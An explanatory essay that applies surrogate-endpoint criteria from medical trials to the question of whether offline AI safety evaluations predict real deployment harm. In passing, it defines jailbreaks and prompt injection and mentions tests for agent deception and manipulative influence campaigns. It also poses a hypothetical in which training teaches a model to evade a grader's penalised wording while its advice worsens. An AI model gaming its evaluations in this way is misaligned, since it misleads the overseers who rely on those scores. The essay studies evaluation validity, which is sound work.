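# Can offline safety evaluations stand in for deployment outcomes? Surrogate-endpoint criteria applied to frontier AI models

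## What is a surrogate endpoint, and what is an offline safety evaluation?

An offline safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves where safety is at stake. A developer or an outside evaluator runs it away from live users, usually before release. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, rely heavily on these tests when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions. The deployment outcome is what the model does in real use, from the rate of bad outputs to the harm people suffer, and it is what people have reason to care about. A release decision therefore relies on inferring the deployment outcome from the test, and that inference can be wrong.

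Medical researchers have long made the same kind of inference. Drug trials often measure something quick and convenient, such as blood pressure, in place of the strokes or deaths that doctors want to prevent. Statisticians call the convenient measurement a surrogate endpoint, and since 1989 they have developed criteria for when it may replace the outcome. We can judge safety evaluations by the same criteria.

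### Surrogate and true endpoints

An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that investigators analyse to answer a trial's question. The true endpoint is the outcome they ultimately care about. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary shared by US health agencies, defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for direct evidence about a patient's survival, daily functioning or sense of health. A better surrogate reading is valuable only as a predictor of benefit to the patient.

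Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate endpoint. *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a guide from the US drug regulator, the FDA, bases the case for it on many trials, across a range of drugs, in which lower systolic pressure went with fewer strokes. A company with a new blood-pressure drug can therefore run a smaller, faster trial without waiting for strokes to happen. Surrogate endpoints were the basis for 45 percent of the new drugs that the agency approved from 2010 to 2012.

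Surrogate endpoints are attractive mostly for practical reasons. The biostatistician DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, lists smaller samples, shorter follow-up, less difficulty and lower cost. Surrogates are even more attractive when the true outcome is rare. In a talk printed in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), his colleague Thomas Fleming gave the example of patients who carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria in the gut, a few of whom develop bloodstream infections. A trial of a drug against those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted to check instead whether the drug cleared the bacteria from the gut. Researchers sometimes also have an ethical reason to use a surrogate, when measuring the true endpoint would mean withholding a treatment that everyone believes in, although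 that belief can be mistaken, as cardiologists learned in 1989.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats outside the normal rhythm. Research in the 1980s showed that survivors with many such beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Drugs that suppressed the beats already existed, and doctors expected them to prevent these deaths. Mike Lauer, a senior official at the US National Institutes of Health, recalls in the NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, and that many thought a placebo-controlled trial would be unethical.

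The sceptics still got their trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. In a first phase, doctors tried patients on one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats subsided. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and the drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

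This design favored the surrogate because each patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug on the measurement that doctors trusted. If suppressing the beats saved lives, the benefit should have appeared in these patients.

More patients died on the drugs than on placebo. By the time of the preliminary report, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The excess was proportionally larger for the events the drugs were supposed to prevent. Among treated patients, 33 had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, against 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 treated patients (8.3 percent) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent) had died after an average of ten months. Arrhythmia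 killed 43 of the treated patients and 16 of those on placebo, other heart causes killed 17 and 5, and causes outside the heart killed 3 and 5.

In the trial's final analysis, fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and several other non-fatal complications were about equally common in both groups, so measuring these complications too would not have warned the investigators that the drugs were killing patients. The investigators also could not explain why the drugs killed. Without knowing the mechanism, they could discover that the inference from the surrogate had failed only by counting deaths.

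### Why a correlate is not a surrogate

Patients with more premature beats are more likely to die, and CAST did not refute that. The mistake was to infer that a drug that removes these beats would make patients live longer. *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), by Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, is about this mistake, which Fleming sums up as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A surrogate has to predict what an intervention will do to the outcome, which is harder than sorting patients by risk, as a correlate does.

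A marker can correlate strongly with an outcome and still fail to predict how a treatment affects that outcome. In the Institute of Medicine talk, Fleming described a trial in patients with end-stage kidney disease, who tend to have too few red blood cells. Within both the standard-dose and the high-dose group, a red-cell level ten points higher was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised the level by nearly ten points, so deaths would have been expected to fall by at least a quarter, but they rose by about 30 percent.

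Fleming and DeMets distinguish four causal patterns that produce such failures:

- The surrogate lies off the causal path from disease to outcome, so changing it changes nothing: among pregnant women with HIV, low counts of a certain immune cell go with infection of the child, but raising the count with a drug does not reduce transmission.
- The disease causes harm along several paths and the intervention blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate, which makes the treatment look better than it is.
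- The intervention works along a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate is too insensitive to register the effect: gamma-interferon cut serious infections in children with an immune disorder by 70 percent and left the laboratory measure of bacterial killing unchanged.
- The intervention acts on the outcome through some mechanism of its own, unrelated to the disease process, and the surrogate misses it.

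Fleming classifies encainide and flecainide under the last pattern. That is a reasonable reading of the death counts, but it doesn't explain the biological mechanism behind the failure.

All of these patterns except bypassing can lead people to accept a treatment that does nothing or kills patients. Bypassing can lead them to make the more cautious mistake of rejecting a treatment that works.

### The main kinds of offline safety evaluation

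The simplest offline safety evaluation uses a fixed set of requests. The evaluator sends the model a list of harmful requests, and usually a second list of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and counts how often the model complies with the harmful ones and refuses the harmless ones. A grader, which may be a person or another language model, decides which replies are acceptable. If the grader marks 12 replies in 1,000 as unacceptable, the score is 1.2 percent. The score depends on the requests and the grader's judgement as well as on the model. Some sets consist of whole conversations, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply after several turns.

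In red-teaming, people or other models search for ways to make the system misbehave instead of working through a fixed list. They may look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, or try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that there is none. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that capability tests have the same limitation, since they can confirm that a model has a capability but can never prove that it lacks it.

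Dangerous-capability tests examine the most a model could do, regardless of what it tends to do by default. Evaluators may give it tools, extra training or many attempts, and developers also keep "helpful-only" versions without safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, with some uncertainty. Such a result is far removed from any deployment outcome, because harm would also require a person with the intent and the means, and safeguards that fail.

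In simulated agent tasks, the model uses tools over many steps, for example to write and run code or operate a computer, in an environment built by the evaluator. The evaluator may ask it to carry out an attack, or may give it an ordinary job and watch for deception or attempts to get around a restriction. How much can be learned from the score depends on how realistic the simulation is. For example, Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a manipulative influence campaign, and the model scored in the range that the company associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic did not treat this surrogate result as equivalent to the real outcome. It classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

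### How scores enter release decisions

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) says the purpose of these tests is to inform developers about the downstream risks of a release. The large developers have written that purpose into policy. Under these policies, a model must pass what Grey and Segerie call "evaluation gates", which are tests in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, before development or release goes ahead.

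In 2026 the practical question is often which safeguards to attach to a model and who may use it, more than whether to release it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters. After the weapons tests, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable. After the cybersecurity tests, in which the model matched or beat its predecessor, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, though outside testers also contributed to the launch decision. It kept the two-version arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The headings from the new system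 card that appear in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) are much the same as before: biological threats, cyber, harmlessness, agentic safety and prompt injection.

Some of these decisions rest on one inference built on another. At the launch of the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, for Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This is plausible, but it assumes that a score for one product carries over to another, and a drug regulator would want to see that kind of assumption tested.

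### Intervention, score and outcome

Software companies have their own version of the randomised trial, the A/B test, in which they assign live users at random to the current version of a product or a changed one and compare the two groups. A/B tests take time and expose real people to the change, so companies would like to skip them when an offline score looks good enough. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, treats the decision to skip the test as a surrogate problem, with each product change in the role of a clinical trial. Its main example is an AI agent for customer support. Offline, a grader judges whether sampled replies resolve the customer's problem correctly and within company policy. The outcome is whether the problem stays solved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact from the customer within seven days.

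Three symbols carry the comparison. T is the intervention, the change under judgement. S is the surrogate score, and Y is the true endpoint.

| | Arrhythmia trial | Support agent in Schultzberg | Frontier model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Encainide or flecainide instead of placebo | A change to the agent, such as a revised prompt | A new model, safety-training step or system prompt |
| S | Premature beats on a heart monitor | Share of sampled replies that the grader accepts | Score on an offline safety evaluation |
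| Y | Death | Problem solved, no further contact in seven days | Rate of bad outputs in real use, or harm to people |

All four failure patterns could plausibly occur with AI safety evaluations. Models that score higher on an ethics quiz might also behave better, but training a model on the quiz might improve only its score. Safety training might reduce harmful replies to single questions when most of the harm comes from long conversations. A developer that bans abusive accounts might reduce harm without changing the model's score. As with the arrhythmia drugs, a training step might raise refusals on the test set but, through a side effect that no test covers, make the model worse for users in distress.

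The comparison is first strained at T, because a drug is fixed but an AI model reaches people inside a product that changes. Even for drugs, the FDA warns that therapies which improved a validated surrogate in one setting have proved useless or harmful in another, usually because of effects that the surrogate does not measure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where a system prompt, the standing text that precedes each conversation, contains safety instructions. The same weights therefore get different scores under different instructions. The way people use models also changes as they try them in new settings and learn what they can get from them.

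Developers also change products after release, sometimes substantially. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Whereas pharmacies in 1989 stocked the same flecainide that the trial's patients had taken, the Fable 5 available to biologists after the August change was no longer quite the product launched in June.

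## What do Prentice's criteria require of a safety score?

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a stricter meaning for "surrogate". Other statisticians used the word for any convenient measurement that correlated well enough with the true endpoint. Prentice wanted to reserve it for measurements that could replace the true endpoint in comparisons of treatments. His conditions are demanding, and AI developers would find them hard even to check, but they help show where the inference from a test score to harm can fail.

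### The definition and the four criteria

Trials usually test the null hypothesis that a treatment makes no difference. Prentice defined a surrogate as a measurement S for which a test of no effect on S is also a valid test of no effect on the true outcome, Y. For a safety score to meet this definition, an update must change the score if and only if it changes harm. Prentice considered also requiring the surrogate to predict the size of the effect, but he thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply. A score can therefore meet his definition without predicting how much harm an update prevents.

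The definition also ties a surrogate to the treatments under comparison. Prentice wrote that blood pressure readings may serve for comparing blood-pressure drugs but are unlikely to serve for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. The refusal rate on harmful requests might be a fair surrogate for comparing two ways of training refusals but useless for judging a new memory feature. Nobody can validate an evaluation once for every purpose. Even among similar updates, a developer has to assume comparability, meaning that the relationship between score and harm carries over to the next update.

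Prentice turned the definition into conditions that statisticians could check against data. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set them out as a list of four. If T is a model update, S the grade that a conversation receives and Y harm to the user, they read as follows:

1. T affects S. The update changes how often conversations fail.
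2. T affects Y. The update changes how often users come to harm.
3. S predicts Y. Harm is more common after failed conversations than after passed ones.
4. P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S). Among conversations with the same grade, the risk of harm is the same whichever version of the model took part.

A developer with enough data could test the first three criteria as ordinary associations, and a reasonable evaluation might well pass. The fourth is much harder to meet. Prentice explained that it requires the surrogate to have "precisely the same relationship to the true endpoint" under every treatment in the comparison, and he was "somewhat pessimistic" that many measurements would. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group had lower blood pressure, less smoking and lower cholesterol than the control group, but not the expected difference in deaths from heart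 disease. He thought one possible reason was that years of high risk cause damage that later improvement never fully undoes.

Prentice's main example shows how the fourth criterion constrains the choice of a surrogate. Cancer researchers wanted to judge mammography programmes by counting advanced breast cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The category "advanced" then has to meet two competing demands. It must be broad enough that the cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women whose cancers fall inside it face the same risk whether or not they were in a screening programme.

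The "fail" category in a safety test's grading instructions has the same problem. If the grader passes borderline replies, some passed conversations will end in harm, and an update could raise or lower that harm without changing the score. If the grader fails all borderline replies, the failures will include both trivial and dangerous ones. An update that removes only the trivial failures then leaves the remaining ones more dangerous on average, which again violates the criterion. Finer grades may help. Prentice suggested something similar for cancer trials that record only whether a tumour disappears, since two drugs might differ in how often they partly shrink tumours.

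### Why the criteria work

The overall risk of harm under one version of a model is an average. Take the risk at each possible score, weight it by how often that version gets the score, and add up the results:

P(Y | T) = sum over all scores s of P(Y | S = s, T) × P(S = s | T)

Under the fourth criterion the risk at a given score does not depend on the version, so T drops out of the first factor:

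P(Y | T) = sum over all scores s of P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | T)

The two versions can now differ only in how often each score occurs. If the update doesn't change the distribution of scores, both versions have the same average harm, so the update can affect harm only if it also affects the scores. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) gives this derivation for outcomes that either happen or do not, such as a heart attack.

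Developers mostly want to reason in the other direction, from a better score to less harm. The fourth criterion does not justify that step by itself, as *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out against what it calls popular belief. For a pass/fail score, the third criterion supplies the missing part. Subtracting the old version's average from the new one's gives

effect on harm = change in the fail rate × (risk after a fail − risk after a pass)

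The third criterion guarantees that the factor in brackets is not zero, so a change in the fail rate implies a change in harm. If failures are the more dangerous conversations, a lower fail rate implies less harm.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that an update cuts the share of failed conversations from 10 percent to 5 percent. Both before and after the update, harm follows 2 percent of failed conversations and 0.1 percent of passed ones. The failure rate halves, but harm falls by only about a third, because some passed conversations also lead to harm.

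| Per 100,000 conversations | Old model | Update, same risks | Update, riskier passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed conversations | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Harm after a fail | 200 (2%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| Passed conversations | 90,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Harm after a pass | 90 (0.1%) | 95 (0.1%) | 285 (0.3%) |
| Total harm | 290 | 195 | 385 |

If the risks stay the same, harm falls from 290 to 195 cases per 100,000. The formula gives the same reduction of 95 cases when the 5-percentage-point drop in the fail rate is multiplied by the risk difference of 1.9 percentage points.

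In the last column, the update also raises the risk after a pass to 0.3 percent. This could happen if training taught the model to avoid the wording the grader penalises while its advice became slightly worse. Harm then rises to 385, although the score improves by the same amount as before.

The first three criteria hold in that column. The update changed the score, it changed harm, and failed conversations are still far more dangerous than passed ones. None of these criteria requires the effects to go in a particular direction, so an update that makes things worse can also satisfy them. The fourth criterion fails because a passed conversation carries three times the risk under the new version.

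A much smaller shift would have cancelled the benefit. If the risk after a pass were 0.2 percent, there would be 190 cases among passed conversations and 100 among failed ones after the update, which brings the total back to 290. Because most conversations pass, raising their risk by a tenth of a percentage point offsets the gain from halving the failures.

### Scores with more than two values

Many safety scores are graded, for instance by severity, and for these the four criteria no longer guarantee that a changed score means changed harm. Buyse and Molenberghs show this with artificial data for a surrogate with three levels. The risk of the bad outcome is 20 percent at the lowest level, 50 percent in the middle and 80 percent at the highest, in both arms. Without treatment, 10 percent of patients are at the lowest level, 60 percent in the middle and 30 percent at the highest. With treatment,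 the shares are 30, 20 and 50 percent. The treatment changes the surrogate, the surrogate predicts the outcome, and the fourth criterion holds exactly. Yet 56 percent of patients have the bad outcome in each arm, because the larger share at the lowest level offsets the larger share at the highest.

Prentice had already ruled out such exact cancellation by assumption. He thought the assumption would usually be harmless, but that investigators should justify it using what they know about how risk varies with the surrogate.

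An average severity score can improve while harm increases. Suppose harm follows 0.1 percent of conversations graded 0, 0.2 percent of those graded 1, and 5 percent of those graded 2. An update changes the shares of the three grades from 90, 9 and 1 percent to 96, 2 and 2 percent. Average severity falls from 0.11 to 0.06 because there are far fewer minor faults, but harm rises from 158 to 200 cases per 100,000 conversations because the rare serious faults double. This happens even though the risk at each grade is the same for both versions. A developer who reports a graded score therefore has to look at the whole distribution and know roughly how steeply harm rises from one grade to the next.

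### Checking the fourth criterion

To test the fourth criterion, statisticians estimate the effect of treatment on the outcome among patients with the same surrogate value. The surrogate fails if a clear effect remains. If no significant effect remains, the surrogate may be good, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) concludes that the criteria can identify a poor surrogate but never validate a good one, since that would mean proving a null hypothesis.

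This matters a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose the update that doubled the risk of harm in passed conversations to 0.2 percent, and so prevented no harm, were tested in a live trial with 10,000 conversations on each version. Among passed conversations, the developer would expect about 9 cases of harm with the old model and 19 with the new one. A difference of this size would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the developer could report that the data were consistent with the fourth criterion. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need roughly 23,500 passed conversations per version, each with a known outcome.

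Buyse and Molenberghs use a real trial to show that a non-significant result can be weak evidence for a surrogate. The trial compared interferon with a placebo in 190 patients with sight loss from macular degeneration. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart after six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines after a year. Interferon roughly doubled the odds of both. Among patients with the same six-month result, its remaining effect on the one-year result was not significant (odds ratio 1.44, p = 0.34), so the surrogate formally passed all four tests. But Buyse and Molenberghs estimated that the six-month result accounted for less than half of interferon's effect on the one-year result.

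The test can also reject a good surrogate. Callegaro and Tibaldi (2019), in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, simulated trials of 5,000 people in which an immune measurement explained all of a vaccine's protection. When the vaccine was about 95 percent effective, so that infections among the vaccinated were very rare, analysis with a standard statistical model wrongly showed a leftover effect in 34 percent of the simulated trials, instead of the intended 5 percent. The model's relationship between the measurement and the risk was too simple, and adding a term for curvature reduced the error rate to 4 percent.

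Noise in the surrogate has a similar effect. Freedman and colleagues studied a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug and noted that one person's cholesterol varies from one reading to the next. Adjusting for a single reading would therefore leave some apparent drug effect even if cholesterol fully explained the drug's effect. A safety grade is similarly noisy if the grader makes mistakes. A developer who finds a leftover effect may have a bad test, a bad grader or a badly fitting model, and can't tell which from the significance test alone.

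### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues wanted a better answer than "not significant", so they proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for S ÷ effect before adjusting)

If a surrogate met Prentice's standard perfectly, no treatment effect would remain after adjusting for it, and it would score 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower end of the score's 95 percent confidence interval was above 0.5, or above 0.75.

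They tried this on the cholesterol trial, which followed 3,806 middle-aged men for an average of 7.4 years. The drug reduced heart attacks and deaths from heart disease. Adjusting for cholesterol after one year halved the estimated effect, so the proportion explained was 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. In the macular degeneration trial, the proportion was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that the macular degeneration interval would have narrowed to 0.22 to 0.75 with ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results.

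The intervals are so wide because the denominator is the treatment effect on the true endpoint, which trials often estimate poorly. Freedman and colleagues found that this effect should be at least four times its standard error. They calculated that if it is only twice its standard error, roughly the threshold for statistical significance, a trial has at most a 39 percent chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half of the effect. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that investigators with strong enough evidence about the true endpoint to meet the fourfold standard hardly need a surrogate.

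The proportion explained also isn't a true proportion, because it can exceed 1 or fall below 0 when the effect through the surrogate and the rest of the effect have opposite signs. In the worked example with 385 cases, the better score accounts for 95 fewer cases and the riskier passes for 190 more, so the proportion explained is minus 100 percent. When the total stays at 290, the denominator is zero and the proportion is undefined. The result also depends on the scale. In an illustration by Freedman and colleagues, the same results give 0.50 on one measure of risk and 0.73 on another. A developer can reasonably use the proportion explained as a rough description after a large trial, but a release rule should not depend on it.

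### Common causes of score and harm

A bigger trial would give tighter intervals, but it would not remove confounding between the surrogate and the outcome. Investigators can randomise the treatment but not the surrogate value, which arises afterwards and depends on both the patient and the treatment. If some characteristic of the patient affects both the surrogate and the outcome, patients with the same surrogate value in the two arms may differ in that characteristic. MacCormick and colleagues list this as a further weakness of Prentice's criteria, which do not account for such common causes.

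In AI safety, a user's situation is an obvious common cause of failed conversations and harm. Someone in a crisis may ask questions that the model handles badly, and may also be likely to come to harm whatever the model replies. In the earlier example, harm followed 0.2 percent of passed conversations after the update, and the total stayed at 290 cases. The new model's acceptable-looking replies may be more dangerous, or the update may have had no effect on anyone. In the second case, the 5,000 conversations that used to fail and now pass may belong to people in crisis, 2 percent of whom come to harm as before. Those 100 cases now count in the passed group, raising its total from 90 to 190, or 0.2 percent of 95,000.

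In both cases the fourth criterion correctly fails, because the score improved but harm did not fall. A developer would respond differently to each, however. In the first case, the update did damage that the developer should find and repair. In the second, the grader was mostly detecting which users were vulnerable. Common causes can also hide a real effect if the conversations that newly pass come from unusually safe users, making the average pass look safer than it is.

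### The surrogate paradox

Since 2007, statisticians have used the term "surrogate paradox" for the most dangerous way a surrogate can fail. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes it in terms of average causal effects: the treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. CAST is the usual example.

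MacCormick and colleagues recommend three questions by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging whether a surrogate might mislead in this way. The first is whether the treatment might harm patients by some route that bypasses the surrogate, as with the riskier passes in the worked example. The second is whether the link between surrogate and outcome might come from a common cause, as with the users in crisis. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate.

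The last possibility is easy to overlook when a developer reports one score for all users. Suppose that in 99,000 of 100,000 conversations a bad reply only annoys the user, while in the other 1,000 one failure in ten leads to harm. An update cuts failures in the large group from 10 to 4 percent but raises them in the small group from 5 to 15 percent. The overall failure rate drops from about 10 to about 4 percent, while cases of harm rise from 5 to 15. Separate scores for the two groups would have revealed the problem, provided the developer knew which group each user belonged to.

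MacCormick and colleagues think investigators can be more confident in the surrogate if the answer to all three questions is "probably not". The answers rest on background knowledge and judgement, and a "maybe" does not prove that the surrogate is bad. Investigators can test the conditions in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* on observed data, which is an advantage only where somebody has recorded outcomes.

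With a pass/fail score, the formula fixes the direction of the effect and so excludes the paradox, but only if Prentice's fourth criterion really holds in the comparison at hand, which nobody can prove. It gives no such protection with an average severity score, as the example with three grades showed. MacCormick and colleagues therefore warn that meeting the criteria does not rule the paradox out.

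### Principal stratification

The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around common causes in 2002. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that it starts from the idea that each patient has two potential surrogate values, one under each treatment, only one of which investigators observe. Frangakis and Rubin grouped patients by this pair of values. A patient's group, or principal stratum, does not depend on the assigned treatment, so comparing treatments within a stratum remains a fair randomised comparison.

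With a pass/fail score, conversations fall into four strata: those that would pass with both versions, those that would fail with both, those that the update turns from fail to pass, and those that it turns from pass to fail. According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, a good surrogate should show little or no treatment effect on the outcome where the surrogate value stays the same and some effect where it changes. Frangakis and Rubin called the first requirement causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it has affected the surrogate.

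This separates the two explanations for why harm stayed at 290 after the update. If the new model's acceptable-looking replies had become more dangerous, harm would have risen among conversations that pass with either version, and causal necessity would fail. If instead the newly passing conversations came from people in crisis, the update would have had no effect on harm in any stratum. Causal necessity would hold, but the score would still be useless because turning fails into passes prevented no harm.

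In medicine, nobody can give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point, so investigators need strong assumptions to infer the missing value. AI developers can send one request to both versions of a model and grade both replies, which reveals the stratum directly, apart from random variation between replies. This works less well in long conversations, where the user's second message depends on the model's first answer. Developers also can't observe harm under both versions, since a real user experiences only one version of the conversation.

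### Missing pairs and absolute risk

The calculations so far have assumed that each conversation has both a grader's score and a record of whether harm followed. A clinical trial normally provides such pairs, because each patient has both a heart-monitor reading and a recorded survival or death. Offline safety evaluations usually don't, because nobody acts on the replies to an evaluator's requests, and a real conversation followed by harm has no offline score. Schultzberg concludes that Prentice's condition "cannot be naturally assessed" in ordinary offline evaluation.

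A developer cannot fill the gap by giving every user the overall score of the model version they used. Suppose the old version failed 10 percent of test conversations and the new one failed 5 percent. Each user's score then identifies their version, so knowing the version as well adds no information. The fourth criterion therefore holds automatically, even if the new version tripled the rate of harm.

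Grading live conversations and following up the same users would pair each user's score with that user's outcome. This would be a useful check on the grader, but it would not show whether the evaluator's written requests resemble what users ask. The alternative is to use past updates rather than individual users as the unit, and compare effects across many of them. According to Schultzberg, the two approaches can disagree completely, because changes in the offline score may predict changes in the live outcome even where Prentice's condition fails, and may fail to predict them where it holds.

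Prentice wanted surrogates to be informative about "differential treatment effects", meaning whether patients do better on one treatment than on another. A developer deciding whether to release a model often needs to know whether its absolute risk is low enough, which the criteria were never meant to establish. For instance, Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern how much help a model could give an attacker, and a model that gives slightly less help than its predecessor might still exceed them.

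If the risk of harm in the worked example were one percentage point higher after every conversation, whether it passed or failed, with both the old and new versions, the totals would be 1,290 and 1,195 instead of 290 and 195. The difference would still be 95, the four criteria would still hold, and the score would be as good a surrogate as before. But it would carry no information about the extra 1,000 cases for each version, which might decide whether the model should be on the market at all.

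To estimate the absolute level of harm, a developer would need the fail rate in live use and the risk of harm after both passed and failed live conversations. The fail rate on a test set is a poor substitute for the live rate because evaluators fill their sets with difficult and hostile requests that may be rare among ordinary users. "No release" is the right control arm for the release decision, but it has no surrogate score because an unreleased model has no live conversations to grade.

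## When does a change in a score predict a change in deployment?

A developer can compare score changes with outcome changes across updates, even if it can't match the score and outcome of a single conversation. Each update that goes through a live test provides a pair of numbers, the change in the offline score and the change in the outcome among users. With enough pairs, the developer can see whether the updates that raised the score most also improved the outcome most. Medical statisticians call this link trial-level surrogacy, because each clinical trial supplies one pair.

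Trial-level surrogacy requires only that an update's effect on the score predict its effect on the deployment outcome. Unlike Prentice's fourth criterion, it doesn't require the score to account for all of the update's effect on that outcome.

### One point for each trial

The statisticians Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, proposed fitting a straight line through the results of many trials:

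effect on Y = a + b × effect on S + scatter

If the slope b is zero, the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome. The scatter is how far the trials fall from the line, and with no scatter the prediction would be perfect. The intercept a is the average effect on the outcome when the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged. It should be close to zero, because otherwise the treatment must also affect the outcome in a way the surrogate does not capture. For a safety score, a negative intercept would mean that updates with no effect on the score tend to make users less safe.

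Daniels and Hughes applied this to 15 HIV trials. The surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the outcome was AIDS or death. One trial compared two doses of didanosine with the standard drug, zidovudine. After six months, patients had gained an average of 16 more CD4 cells on the higher dose than on zidovudine, and 22 more on the lower dose. Yet the estimated rate of AIDS or death was about 20 percent higher on the higher dose than on zidovudine, and 30 percent lower on the lower dose. The 20 percent increase could easily be due to chance. Still, a researcher would have rejected CD4 cells as a surrogate after seeing only the higher-dose comparison and accepted them after seeing only the lower-dose one.

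Using many trials also solves a problem with the proportion explained. A trial in which the surrogate improves a lot and the outcome doesn't change is strong evidence against the surrogate, but the proportion explained is unreliable there because its denominator, the treatment's effect on the outcome, is close to zero. In the regression, such a trial is a point far from the line.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, measured how closely the trials follow the line. Their trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in effects on Y that the effects on S account for. In its simplest form it is

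R² = (covariance of the two effects)² ÷ (variance of effects on S × variance of effects on Y)

If R² is 1, every trial lies on the line. If it is 0, the effects on S do not help predict the effects on Y. Both variances are variances of the true effects, which investigators can only estimate.

Their first example was chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with the time until the cancer progresses as a surrogate for survival. Four trials were too few, so they treated each hospital in the two largest as a small trial of its own, which gave them 50 points and an R² of 0.94. They also returned to the macular degeneration trial, this time comparing average changes in sight at six months and a year instead of counting patients who had lost several lines on the eye chart. On this measure interferon had no significant effect at either time, so Prentice's criteria could not show whether the surrogate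 was valid. Across 36 treatment centres the R² was 0.69, which they judged too low for a reliable surrogate.

A developer could likewise split one large live test by country or language. But all the points would come from the same update, so a close fit would be weak evidence about any other update.

A surrogate can predict outcomes for individual patients without predicting treatment effects across trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast-cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery, some of whom have no tumour left when the surgeon operates, which doctors call a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse or death of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But trials in which the new drug produced more complete responses did not reliably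 show fewer relapses and deaths (trial-level R² of 0.03). In another group of breast-cancer trials, where the surrogate was disease-free survival and the outcome was overall survival, the R² was 0.85.

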